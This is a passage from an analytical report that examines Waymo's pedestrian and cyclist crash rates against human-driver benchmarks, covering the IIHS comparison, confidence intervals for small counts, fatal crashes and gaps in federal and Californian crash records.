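| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | 0.03 | 0.24 | −86% |

Waymo (2026) announced these results on 24 September, and its data page still showed them in late November. The results in this series have changed little as the mileage has grown.

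| Release | Driverless miles | Pedestrian injury crashes | Cyclist injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper, 2025 | 56.7 million | −92% | −82% |
| Data through December 2025 | 170.7 million | −92% | −85% |
| Data through March 2026 | over 220 million | −93% | −84% |
| Data through June 2026 | 271.3 million | −93% | −86% |

The first row comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which set out the method for the later releases. The second comes from an earlier version of Waymo's data page and the third from a June post by Waymo (2026). Each release includes all the earlier miles, so the four rows are not independent. But nearly four-fifths of the miles in the last row came after the peer-reviewed paper, so the total would show it by now if Waymo's cars had become much worse around pedestrians as the service spread.

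### How Waymo builds the benchmark

The number of Waymo's own crashes is easy to check against the federal files, but the figures of 93 and 65 are harder to check and leave the most room for disagreement.

To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo uses police crash records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because when two human drivers collide, both drivers' miles are in the human total, whereas a robotaxi fleet's total usually includes the miles of only one vehicle in a crash. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet with the crash rate would make it look nearly twice as bad as it is. This matters less for pedestrian and cyclist crashes,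 most of which involve a single motor vehicle.

Next, Waymo excludes freeway crashes and freeway miles. Hardly anyone walks or cycles on a freeway, so including those miles would make human drivers look safer around pedestrians than they are on city streets.

The third step weights the human record by where Waymo drives. Suppose drivers injure someone 8 times per million miles in a city's centre and twice per million in its outskirts. If people do a fifth of their driving in the centre, the citywide rate is 3.2. A robotaxi fleet that does 70 percent of its driving in the centre should be compared with a rate of 6.2, because human drivers with the same mix of streets would crash that often. Waymo makes this calculation with small map cells and publishes the human crashes, human miles and its own miles for each cell.

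Finally, Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for unreported crashes, using the federal estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Each reported crash therefore represents 1 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.47, actual injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate by 47 percent.

The correction for underreporting is the least certain of these steps. The 32 percent is a national figure for all injury crashes, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between places. It could also differ by type of crash, since a driver who has knocked down a pedestrian is perhaps more likely to call the police than one whose passenger has a minor injury. Even without the correction, the benchmark would predict about 63 pedestrian crashes and 44 cyclist crashes, and Waymo's counts of 7 and 9 would still be 89 and 80 percent lower.

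### The IIHS comparison

The comparison by Teoh and colleagues covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. To account for unreported crashes, they removed from Waymo's count the crashes that a person would not have reported, whereas Waymo adds estimated unreported crashes to the human count.

The researchers disregarded the car's expensive sensors and well-known brand when judging whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted a crash as one that would have been reported if an air bag deployed, because deployment implies a fast impact and a large repair bill. If someone complained of pain but then left the scene, the researchers judged that the crash would probably have gone unreported. They kept cases coded "maybe" in Waymo's total.

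The human crash data come from police reports in the urbanised areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, again without freeways. The Census Bureau defines an urbanised area as the whole built-up region around a city. The human data cover about 900,000 crash involvements in 222 billion miles.

| Crashes | Waymo | Waymo per million miles | Human drivers per million miles | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
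|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The overall result, 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, is strong and would remain so under a stricter reading of the narratives. Jang used a language model to apply a similar test to the same kind of reports and classed 26.8 percent as at least possibly police-reportable, compared with 21.6 percent for Teoh and colleagues. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, the ratio of its crash rate to the human rate would be about 0.40, or 60 percent fewer crashes per mile.

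The rows for pedestrians and cyclists provide little evidence on their own. With only one pedestrian crash, the true rate could be far below that of human drivers or above it. The cyclist crash rate is 1.19 times the human rate, but its interval runs from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times it.

The cyclist figure also depends on borderline judgements. Across all the companies, the three coders found five cyclist crashes that were at least possibly police-reportable, but they answered "yes" for only one. At least two of Waymo's three crashes were therefore "maybe" cases. If only the "yes" case were counted, Waymo would have at most one crash and a ratio of no more than 0.40.

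### Three cyclist crashes against two benchmarks

Waymo's own data and the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues give similar crash rates for Waymo's cars. The IIHS study found 0.02 pedestrian and 0.06 cyclist crashes per million miles, and Waymo's later and larger data give 0.03 for each. With so few crashes, those differences mean little. The two sources' rates for human drivers differ more, by a factor of four for pedestrians (0.34 against 0.08) and nearly five for cyclists (0.24 against 0.05).

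How three cyclist crashes in 50 million miles compares with human driving therefore depends on the benchmark. Under the IIHS benchmark, human drivers would have had about 2.5 such crashes over that distance, so three is close to the human rate. Under Waymo's, they would have had 12, so three is 75% fewer.

| Human benchmark for cyclists | Per million miles | Expected in 50 million miles | Rate ratio for 3 crashes | Interval |
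|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 0.05 | 2.5 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| Waymo, without the correction for unreported crashes | 0.16 | 8.1 | 0.37 | 0.12 to 1.14 |
| Waymo, as published | 0.24 | 12.0 | 0.25 | 0.08 to 0.78 |

The last two intervals are the published one rescaled to the new benchmark. The interval in the bottom row excludes 1, which would mean equal crash rates for Waymo and human drivers, but this comparison isn't quite fair because it adjusts for underreporting twice. Teoh and colleagues had already removed the crashes that a person wouldn't report, and the published benchmark then adds unreported crashes to the human side. The middle row avoids this and is the better comparison. There, Waymo's crash rate is about 63 percent below that of human drivers, with an interval that extends just past 1.

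Waymo had one pedestrian crash in 50 million miles, fewer than expected from human drivers under any of the benchmarks. Over the same distance, human drivers would have about 4 at the IIHS rates, and about 12 at Waymo's benchmark rates without the correction or 17 with it.

### Where the gap between the benchmarks comes from

The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of 1.47 in the difference between the two benchmarks. Without it, Waymo's benchmark is still about 2.8 times the IIHS benchmark for pedestrians and 3.2 times for cyclists.

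Different definitions of a crash can't explain the rest of the difference, because they should have the opposite effect. The IIHS benchmark includes every police-reported crash with a pedestrian or cyclist, even without an injury, while Waymo's includes only injury crashes, so the IIHS rate should be higher. Scooter riders don't explain it either, because Teoh and colleagues left them out of the comparison. Police data don't identify them reliably.

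Neither source's main tables split the pedestrian and cyclist benchmarks by city. Both sources do split the benchmarks for all injury crashes by city, and the difference in those has a clear pattern.

| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | Waymo's benchmark | The same without the correction | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
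| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

Without the correction, the Waymo and IIHS benchmarks almost agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles. Waymo's is about 1.5 times as high as the IIHS one in Austin and 3.6 times as high in San Francisco. San Francisco has the highest rate of the four cities in Waymo's benchmark and the lowest in the IIHS one.

The most likely reason is geography. Teoh and colleagues point out that Waymo drove roughly within San Francisco itself during their study period, while the urbanised area also includes Oakland and other surrounding places. A mile on a suburban road with few pedestrians therefore counts the same as a mile in the middle of San Francisco. The speed limits show how different the roads were. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened where the limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers'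 crashes, although the limit is missing for almost a quarter of the human drivers' crashes.

This would also explain why the gap is wider for pedestrians and cyclists than for crashes in general. For Waymo's mix of cities in 2021–2024, its benchmark for all injury crashes, again without the correction, is about 1.6 times the IIHS figure. People walk and cycle mostly in dense districts, so basing a benchmark on the city centre instead of the whole region should raise pedestrian and cyclist crash rates more than the rate of rear-end crashes.

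Pooling the cities may add to the effect. San Francisco accounts for 32 percent of Waymo's miles in the IIHS study but 12 percent of the human miles, while Los Angeles accounts for 10 percent of Waymo's miles and 41 percent of the human miles. Reweighting the cities to match Waymo's driving changes the ratio for all crashes only from 0.32 to 0.33. It could change the cyclist ratio much more if people in San Francisco cycle more than people in Los Angeles, but the paper does not give cyclist crashes by city.

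Problems with the records may explain some of the San Francisco gap. California's police data often lack coordinates, so Teoh and colleagues matched many crashes to the region by place name. Where the road type was missing, they identified freeways partly by names beginning with "SR-", for state route. But some state routes are ordinary city streets in places. Route 1, for example, runs through San Francisco along 19th Avenue, which has traffic lights and crosswalks. If the researchers removed crashes on such streets by mistake, the calculated human crash rate would be too low, because the miles driven there come from a separate source and would still be counted. They checked satellite images, which should have limited these errors. They also report that the official mileage for San Francisco and Phoenix changed abruptly in 2024, possibly because of a data error.

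The period seems to matter least. Applying Waymo's current city benchmarks to the miles it drove in each city up to 2024 gives an average of 3.55 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the miles through June 2026. The change in where Waymo operates raises the average by only about 6 percent.

In principle, Waymo's benchmark is the better one for pedestrians and cyclists because it compares its cars with people driving in the same districts. But nobody outside the company appears to have checked the size of the San Francisco adjustment. This adjustment matters a lot because the city and its surroundings account for 30 percent of Waymo's miles and 54 percent of the injury crashes that the benchmark predicts. Waymo publishes the data for each map cell, so an outside group could repeat the calculation.

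### Waymo's larger record against the lower benchmark

A reader who distrusts Waymo's benchmark can instead apply the IIHS rates to the 271.3 million miles. This comparison is deliberately harsh on Waymo because it doesn't adjust for where Waymo drives or for unreported human crashes, but counts every alleged injury in Waymo's crashes, including some that nobody would have reported to the police.

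| | Expected at the IIHS rate | Waymo | Difference | Interval for the rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 23 | 7 | −69% | 0.12 to 0.63 |
| Cyclists | 14 | 9 | −34% | 0.30 to 1.25 |

The reduction for pedestrians remains even in this test, so it doesn't depend on how Waymo built the benchmark. The reduction for cyclists shrinks to a third and could be due to chance. However, the interval would fall below 1 if the human rate were about a quarter higher than the IIHS figure, and underreporting alone would probably account for that difference. A real reduction for cyclists is therefore likely, but its size is much less certain than the published 86 percent suggests.

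### Who did the counting

Waymo employs the people who designed the method, chose the benchmark and wrote up the results, and it gains commercially if its cars look safe. The company can reply that most of the work is open to inspection. Its crash counts come from the federal reports, and it publishes the report number of every crash it includes and the group it assigned each one to. Journal reviewers have examined the method. The main independent study handled unreported crashes differently and also found far fewer crashes overall.

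These studies are not fully independent, though. Teoh and colleagues took both the miles and the narratives from Waymo, since no other source exists. In 7.5 percent of the crashes whose coded fields recorded an injury, Jang's model classified the crash as not police-reportable because the operator's narrative never mentioned the injury. The group of experts is also small. Teoh, Kidd, several Waymo researchers and Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan are among the co-authors of a checklist of good practice for these studies. Waymo's June post quoted Flannagan praising the consistency of the results. Agreeing on methods in advance is good scientific practice, but it makes agreement between the studies somewhat less surprising.

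On Waymo's own benchmark, the difference for pedestrians is so large that the company would have to have overstated its miles thirteenfold or left 86 injury crashes out of its reports to erase it. A modest bias in the benchmark is more plausible. The comparison with the IIHS rates suggests that such a bias could matter for the cyclist result but could not change the direction of the pedestrian result.

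### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has a driver who can be hurt, while a robotaxi often drives empty to its next passenger. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes happened with nobody on board. Of those 31, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes involving occupied Waymo cars.

Jang found that 28 percent of 167 driverless crashes caused an injury, against 66 percent of comparable crashes with human drivers. For robotaxis with people inside, the share was 44 percent, so empty cars explain about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity. This seriously qualifies Waymo's claim of 82 percent fewer injury crashes of all kinds. The company replies that crashes with a deployed air bag are down by the same percentage, and air bags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

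The objection is weak for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, because the person most likely to be hurt is outside the car. A crash in which a Waymo hits a cyclist counts the same whether or not the car is carrying passengers.

Empty driving also adds traffic. Suppose half of Waymo's miles were empty and each passenger would otherwise have driven the same trip. Waymo would then drive two miles for every human mile it replaced. At its published crash rates, the same amount of passenger travel would still involve 85 percent fewer pedestrian injury crashes and 72 percent fewer cyclist injury crashes. The benefit disappears for trips that replace a walk or a bus ride, since those add a car to the road. Teoh and colleagues warn that more traffic could reduce or even reverse the gain for the population as a whole.

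Waymo replies that driving would have to increase by more than 80 percent before crashes rose. That calculation doesn't work whether or not robotaxis replace car trips. If they do, they could drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replace before injury crashes increased, while if they don't, every additional mile adds some risk.

### Miles in place of encounters

A crash rate per mile counts a mile on an empty street at four in the morning the same as a mile past a school at drop-off time. If robotaxis met fewer people per mile than human drivers do, their rate would be lower even if they drove no better. A rate per encounter with people would be a better measure, as it would for crashes at crosswalks.

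Waymo's weighting by location partly addresses this. It compares Waymo's miles in a crowded district with human drivers' crashes in the same district, where those drivers also meet many pedestrians. But the weighting uses annual averages, so it can't account for the time of day. In the IIHS data, 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. If this is because Waymo does more of its driving at night, its cars may meet fewer people per mile, but those people are harder for human drivers to see and more likely to have been drinking. Waymo notes that crash rates per mile are generally higher late at night.

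The choice of streets could also bias the result in either direction. Routing software may avoid the busiest street in a district, but a taxi has to stop at the kerb outside bars, stations and theatres, often next to a cycle lane. A comparison with human taxi drivers would account for much of this, but Waymo says that no public source has the necessary crash and mileage data across a wide range of outcomes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* used state filings to compare automated vehicles in San Francisco with human Uber drivers, but its rates ranged from about 14 to 64 crashes per million miles, depending on the operator and kind of driving. Rates that high must include many trivial contacts, so the study can't serve as the missing benchmark.

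Different exposure is unlikely to fully explain Waymo's lower pedestrian crash rate. For it to do so, human drivers in the same map cells would have to encounter pedestrians about 13 times as often per mile as Waymo does. For cyclists, it would have to be 7 times as often. A difference of two or three times seems possible, but that would still leave a substantial, though smaller, reduction.

### Average drivers and attentive ones

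The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired, speeding or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues therefore caution that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself make a robotaxi "safe". It shows that the car drives better than people actually do, but not necessarily better than they could.

A city that wants to know what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic should compare them with the average human driver, because that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The careful driver in the Santa Monica dispute is a stricter standard. Waymo's simulated drivers can be compared with its cars in individual conflicts, but calculating a crash rate for careful drivers would require knowing how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

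A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, compared Waymo's liability claims with those for human-driven cars in general and for recent models, which have better safety equipment. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 percent fewer than the recent models, so newer equipment accounts for very little of the difference. Drivers of recent models can still be distracted, and the claims are not specific to pedestrians or cyclists.

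To match Waymo's cars on Waymo's benchmark, a careful human would have to avoid about 12 of every 13 pedestrian injury crashes that average drivers have. That would be hard even for someone who never drinks or looks at a phone, because some pedestrians step out too late for anyone to stop. With the IIHS rates, a driver would match Waymo's cars on cyclist crashes by avoiding about a third of those that average drivers have, and many careful drivers may well do that. The data therefore support a claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians than average drivers do, and probably fewer than most careful drivers do. For cyclists, the data support only the comparison with average drivers.

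### Other companies and other places

None of these rates can be applied to another company. IIHS's president, David Harkey, described the driverless cars in the study as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but he based that statement on Waymo's rate alone. In Jang's data, which run up to 2024, Waymo accounted for 455 of the 456 crashes that companies coded as having no operator of any kind. Including cars with a remote operator brings the total to 576, but nearly all the added crashes came from Cruise, which no longer runs robotaxis.

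The evidence on other companies comes from the mix of their crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged 35 percent of Cruise's reported crashes at least possibly police-reportable, compared with 18 percent of Waymo's. Among those crashes that involved a driverless car, Cruise's car was or may have been the main contributor in 22 percent and Waymo's in 16 percent. The two companies evidently had rather different records, though both ran driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. Jang also found that, when he left out the dominant operator, the remaining automated vehicles still seldom hit the car ahead compared with how often they were hit from behind. That is encouraging, but it covers only rear-end crashes and does not show how often those vehicles crash overall.

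Zoox had 10 crashes in the IIHS data that were at least possibly police-reportable. Human drivers have 10 such crashes in about 2.5 million miles, so Zoox's crash rate was lower than theirs only if its vehicles drove more than that during the study period. Nobody outside the company can tell without the mileage. The IIHS results don't cover Tesla's robotaxi service, which began carrying passengers in 2025, after the study period.

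Waymo's own results are also limited to surface streets in five areas with little snow, and they pool several generations of software and hardware. Streets and road users' habits differ in each new city, but injury crashes of all kinds have been below the benchmark in every area so far, by 65 percent (Los Angeles) to 90 percent (San Francisco).

California's monthly mileage reports, which began in August 2026, may soon allow researchers to calculate crash rates for other companies' test vehicles in the state. Teoh and colleagues recommend a national requirement to report miles by month and location, separately for driverless and supervised driving. Researchers could then calculate a rate for any company with enough miles, but they would still need a human benchmark for the streets where it drives.

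## What small and incomplete datasets can show

Waymo's results for pedestrians and cyclists come from seven and nine injury crashes, respectively. Figures like these are subject to chance error and recording error. Chance error arises because crashes are partly random, so a fleet that drives equally well next year may have a few more or a few fewer. This error shrinks as crashes accumulate. Recording error arises when a report is missing or when it omits or misstates a fact, and collecting more reports of the same kind does not reduce it.

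More data can make recording errors more misleading. Suppose cyclists are involved in 8 percent of crashes, but coders record a quarter of those cyclists as motorists and so find 6 percent. With 100 reports, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 12.6 percent, which includes the true share, but with 1,000 reports it narrows to 4.6 to 7.7 percent and no longer does.

### Confidence intervals for a handful of crashes

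Statisticians usually describe crash counts with the Poisson distribution, which applies to events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If a fleet averages *m* crashes over some distance, the chance of exactly *k* crashes is

e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

where k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1, and 0! is 1. A confidence interval works backwards from the count to the averages that could plausibly have produced it. Its upper limit is the average at which a count this low or lower would have only a 2.5 percent chance. Its lower limit is the average at which a count this high or higher would have only a 2.5 percent chance.

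A single crash is compatible with a long-run average, m, of anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 crashes. The lower limit solves 1 − e^(−m) = 0.025, and the upper limit solves e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.025.

| Crashes | Where the count comes from | 95% interval for the average | Upper limit ÷ count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waymo and pedestrians, IIHS study | 0.03 to 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 3 | Waymo and cyclists, IIHS study | 0.6 to 8.8 | 2.9 |
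| 7 | Waymo and injured pedestrians, to June 2026 | 2.8 to 14.4 | 2.1 |
| 9 | Waymo and injured cyclists, to June 2026 | 4.1 to 17.1 | 1.9 |

These intervals are wide, but seven crashes are enough to compare with the expected 93 because the difference is so large. Dividing both limits of the interval for seven crashes by 93 gives 3 to 16 percent of the expected number, a reduction of 84 to 97 percent. For cyclists, nine crashes against an expected 65 give a reduction of 74 to 94 percent.

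The calculation treats 93 and 65 as exact. That is reasonable with respect to chance, because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities. Waymo shows this by keeping its own record fixed at 34 air-bag crashes in 71.1 million miles and varying the size of the human dataset. Beyond 100 million human-driven miles, adding more hardly changes the interval. But even a huge human dataset can give the wrong benchmark if police files omit crashes or the two groups drive on different streets, and the interval doesn't include that uncertainty.

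The Poisson calculation also assumes that one crash doesn't make another more likely. Unlike human drivers, who make their mistakes separately, the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so one fault could cause several similar crashes before engineers fix it. The true uncertainty would then be somewhat larger than the table shows.

### Splitting seven crashes by place

Seven crashes are enough to show that Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians than the benchmark predicts, but too few to show where such crashes tend to happen. Waymo's table doesn't give the number that happened at traffic signals. If it was five (71 percent), the 95 percent interval for the true share would run from 29 to 96 percent, so signals could account for a minority of such crashes or nearly all of them. Even if all seven had happened at signals, the true share could be as low as 59 percent. That is also the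 share of all crashes in Kutela's older data that happened at signalised intersections, and most of the crashes in that data involved no pedestrian.

Researchers can work out beforehand how many crashes they need. The power of a study is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and a common target is 80 percent. If automated vehicles use two kinds of crossing equally often and one kind has twice the crash rate of the other, on average two-thirds of the crashes will happen at the riskier kind, compared with half if the rates were equal. Detecting that difference with 80 percent power takes about 70 crashes at the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

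With only seven crashes, the result would be significant only if all of them happened at the same kind of crossing. If one kind is twice as risky as the other, this happens about 6 percent of the time. The data would then include no crashes at the safer kind, so the study would greatly overestimate the difference. Small studies that reach significance often overestimate differences for this reason.

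At its current crash rate, Waymo would have to drive about 2.7 billion miles to record 70 pedestrian injury crashes. It drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would need another 12 years to reach that total. A study would need far more crashes, about 1,600, to detect an effect as small as the 13 percent reduction that cities have measured for leading pedestrian intervals.

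Counting minor contacts would help by enlarging the sample. Teoh and colleagues found 69 contacts with pedestrians, cyclists and micromobility users, about enough for one comparison of this kind. But 54 of those were too slight for a reasonable person to report, and minor contacts may happen in different places from serious injuries. Researchers would also need to know how often the vehicles used each kind of crossing.

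### Deaths, and what a count of zero means

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 0.022 times per million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and the chance of having none is e^(−1.1), or one in three. The upper confidence limit for a count of zero is 3.7 crashes, so the result was compatible with a fatal crash rate more than three times that of human drivers.

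A fleet with no fatal crashes must drive about 167 million miles before the confidence interval for its fatal crash rate excludes the human rate. Waymo passed that distance around the end of 2025, but by then at least two people had died in crashes involving its driverless cars.

The first was in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. According to a summary on the developers' website SegmentFault, a car travelling at high speed hit a driverless Waymo from behind at a red light, and the resulting six-car pile-up killed one person. The second was in Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), which draws on local news and Waymo's statement, reports that a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo, and that less than a second later another vehicle ran over him and drove off.

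At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes in the 271.3 million miles that Waymo had driven by June 2026. Waymo had two, which is two-thirds fewer, but the uncertainty interval runs from 96 percent fewer to 21 percent more. Waymo considers its mileage too low to test for a difference in deaths and doesn't report deaths separately.

Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries. Its published figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death, against 58 expected, a reduction far too large to be chance. According to the city figures, one of the three was in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, and two were in San Francisco, so the two deaths probably account for two of the three. Most of the 58 expected crashes would have involved a serious injury but no death, so the combined result is good evidence about severe crashes but weak evidence about fatal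 ones. The count of three could also rise, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists the crash as "unknown" until it obtains the report.

Neither of the two people who died by June 2026 was a pedestrian or cyclist, but this is only limited evidence of safety because few such deaths were expected. If a third of the six expected fatal crashes involved someone on foot or on a bicycle, human drivers would have had two, and a fleet with the same rate would have none about one time in seven. The count also depends on how involvement is defined. According to the federal report on Platform Aeronaut, the Waymo in Tempe was slowing to let a pedestrian cross a driveway, so the crash fits Kutela's definition of indirect involvement. It was much worse than the bumper damage typical of his cases.

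A pedestrian died soon afterwards, on the night of 7 August 2026. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) places the crash on Maple Avenue in Dallas. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that an SUV travelling at about 35 miles per hour hit the man from behind and threw him about 30 feet, into the lane of an empty Waymo. He struck the left rear side of the Waymo, which had detected him about 150 feet ahead and slowed from 24 to about 5 miles per hour. Police said nobody was at fault.

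The Dallas death doesn't change the comparison of two with six, because it happened after June and outside the five areas in Waymo's mileage. No agency seems to keep a running count of fatal driverless crashes, so there may have been more than three. None of the three accounts describes a moving Waymo hitting the person who died, but all three crashes would count in a comparison that, like the human figures, includes crashes regardless of fault.

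### Rare crashes in regressions, classifiers and association rules

Many studies of Californian crashes use statistical models to look for patterns in a few hundred reports. A regression estimates how several variables together relate to an outcome such as injury. The number of variables it can reliably include depends less on the total number of crashes than on the number with the rarer outcome, and a common rule of thumb is to have at least ten of those per variable. By that rule, the 22 injury crashes in autonomous mode that Ren and colleagues had were enough for two variables, and Kutela's 35 crashes with vulnerable road users would be enough for three.

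A regression can also fail when a category contains very few crashes. Only five of Ren's autonomous-mode crashes happened on streets without a sidewalk on both sides. If none of those five had caused an injury, an ordinary regression would have estimated that injury was infinitely more likely on streets with sidewalks on both sides. Methods that start from cautious assumptions avoid this problem, but the assumptions then largely determine the result.

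Text classifiers use hundreds of words as variables, so some words will look informative by chance. Suppose a classifier learns from 22 relevant narratives and 500 words, each of which appears in a tenth of all reports and has nothing to do with pedestrians. About nine of those words will still appear in at least six of the 22 narratives, nearly three times as often as expected. A classifier that relies on such words is overfitted, and will do well on the reports it was trained on but worse on new ones.

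Researchers check for overfitting by testing the program on reports they held back from training, but those reports also include few relevant cases. If Kutela's support vector machine found 12 of 13 relevant test reports, its true recall could be anywhere from 64 to almost 100 percent. Copying the rare cases, or creating artificial ones between them, balances the training data but adds no information about crashes.

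Association rules also have a multiple-testing problem, because the software searches thousands of combinations and displays the most striking. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 3,800 possible rules that use one or two features to predict another. Suppose cyclists are involved in 10 percent of all crashes but in three of the four crashes on wet roads at unlit junctions. The ratio of those two rates, called the lift, is 7.5. The probability that three or more of any given four crashes would involve a cyclist is only 0.4 percent, but among 1,000 groups of four, about four would show this pattern by chance.

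One remedy is to set a stricter threshold for each test. A researcher who compares 20 features can keep the overall risk of a false alarm near 5 percent by requiring each result to pass at 0.25 percent. Detecting a doubled crash rate then takes about 130 crashes instead of 70. A better remedy for the Californian studies would be to test patterns found in the older reports on the newer ones. For example, the words Kutela identified in reports from 2017 to 2020 could be tested on the several hundred reports filed since. For most questions about pedestrians, a table of hand-coded counts with intervals would be more informative than a model.

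### What is missing from the Californian reports

Recording error is harder to measure, because nothing in the reports shows what they leave out. In the largest attempt, Alam and colleagues asked a language model 25 questions about each of 970 Californian reports and noted which questions it could not answer.

| Fact | Missing |
|---|---|
| Other party's speed | 87.9% |
| Other party's lane | 78.0% |
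| Automated vehicle's lane | 76.5% |
| Automated vehicle's speed | 75.6% |
| Number of lanes on the street | 49.8% |
| Type of street | 44.1% |

On average, the model recovered 97 percent of the broad facts about a crash's setting and 48 percent of the detailed ones. It did best on facts that had their own space on the form and worst on those it had to look up online. Researchers can therefore use the reports to count rear-end crashes, but the reports are much less useful for finding out whether a car was going too fast when a cyclist came up beside it.

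These percentages reflect both the quality of the forms and errors made by the model and the sorting program. For example, the model was supposed to look up the type of street from the address, so a missing answer usually means that the search failed, not that the company left something out.

The figures for speed have a similar problem. The automated vehicle's speed is missing in about 733 of the 970 reports, but the same analysis classifies the vehicle as stopped in 472, which leaves at most 498 moving vehicles. The analysis therefore lists the speed as unknown in at least 235 reports where it was zero. The share of reports in which the speed is really unknown is probably closer to half than to three-quarters.

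Alam and colleagues found inconsistent entries for the vehicles' movements in 70.7 percent of reports. This figure is just as hard to interpret, because they don't separate contradictions within a report from faults in the sorting program. They argue that the inconsistencies are not simply the program's errors, which is probably right, but the published results don't show how many are the companies' errors. The 70.7 percent should therefore not be quoted as the share of reports that contradict themselves.

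The files are awkward for software to process. The California DMV published one form for a January 2026 crash in Los Angeles. In its stored text, unticked boxes contain the word "Off" and ticked ones seem to contain nothing readable, so a program could easily take a ticked box for an empty one. The form also lists six vehicles, whereas the audit allowed one "other party" per crash. The 970 reports list Cruise as both "Cruise LLC" (137) and "GM Cruise LLC" (102), and Zoox with and without a comma, so a program that treated each label as a separate company would split each company's records in two.

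Checking a random sample of reports by hand would show how much of this matters. If the model had labelled 180 out of 200 correctly, its accuracy would be between 85 and 94 percent. But the sample would contain few cyclists. Searching the 901 reports labelled "vehicle" for words such as "bicycle" and "scooter" would find the missing cyclists faster, and one person could probably do it in a day.

### Duplicates, redactions and a break in the series

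The federal file, by contrast, contains more records than incidents. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records and found 977 separate incidents. Companies file updates to their earlier reports, and two companies may have to report the same crash. General Motors and Cruise both reported every Cruise crash, while Waymo and Transdev, the contractor that handled Waymo's test drivers, both reported crashes in supervised testing.

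Counting each row as a separate incident would overstate the total by 73 percent. It would also make a company with a parent or contractor on NHTSA's list seem to crash twice as often as one without. The three researchers removed the duplicates by hand and acknowledge that they may not always have kept the best record of a crash.

Data cleaning cannot restore redacted information. The federal report on the fatal crash in Tempe gives the time as 1:21 a.m. but redacts the day and the streets. News coverage can supply the date of a fatal crash, but news outlets are unlikely to report a minor one, such as a scooter rider scraping a door. California's form for the Los Angeles crash, by contrast, redacts personal details but gives the date and the location, Lilac Place near Vin Scully Avenue.

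Waymo's downloadable crash data fills some of the gaps. It lists the day and location of each crash, which should reduce the 31 possible evenings for the Phoenix left-turn crash to one. Crashes between June and September 2025 have no postcode, because NHTSA dropped that field from its form in June and restored it in September.

Other companies disclose much less than Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an air bag. Waymo leaves most of its crash narratives readable, so the crashes could be sorted by cause. In six of them, someone ran into a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. Tesla redacts almost all the important information, including the narrative. In China, Apollo Go had driven more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, but the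 government publishes no crash data.

Redactions bias comparisons because each company decides what to withhold, whereas facts missing at random would only make the dataset smaller. A study of how robotaxis hit cyclists will mostly describe the companies that explain their crashes, and a company that redacts everything may escape criticism.

Federal reporting rules also changed in June 2025, so reports from before and after that date are not directly comparable. Suppose companies filed 100 reports a month under the old rule, ten of them about pedestrians and cyclists, and the new $1,000 damage threshold removed 40 of the other 90. The share involving pedestrians and cyclists would rise from 10 to 17 percent even if the crashes themselves had not changed. Robotaxis reach the threshold more easily than ordinary cars because, as IIHS points out, a light impact can damage an expensive sensor.

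Researchers can avoid most of the problem by counting only crashes that companies had to report both before and after the change, such as those that deployed an air bag or sent someone to hospital. They could also count every crash in which a vehicle struck a pedestrian or cyclist. These counts would leave out most indirect cases, which provide the evidence on what happens behind a yielding vehicle.

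### Proposed changes to the records

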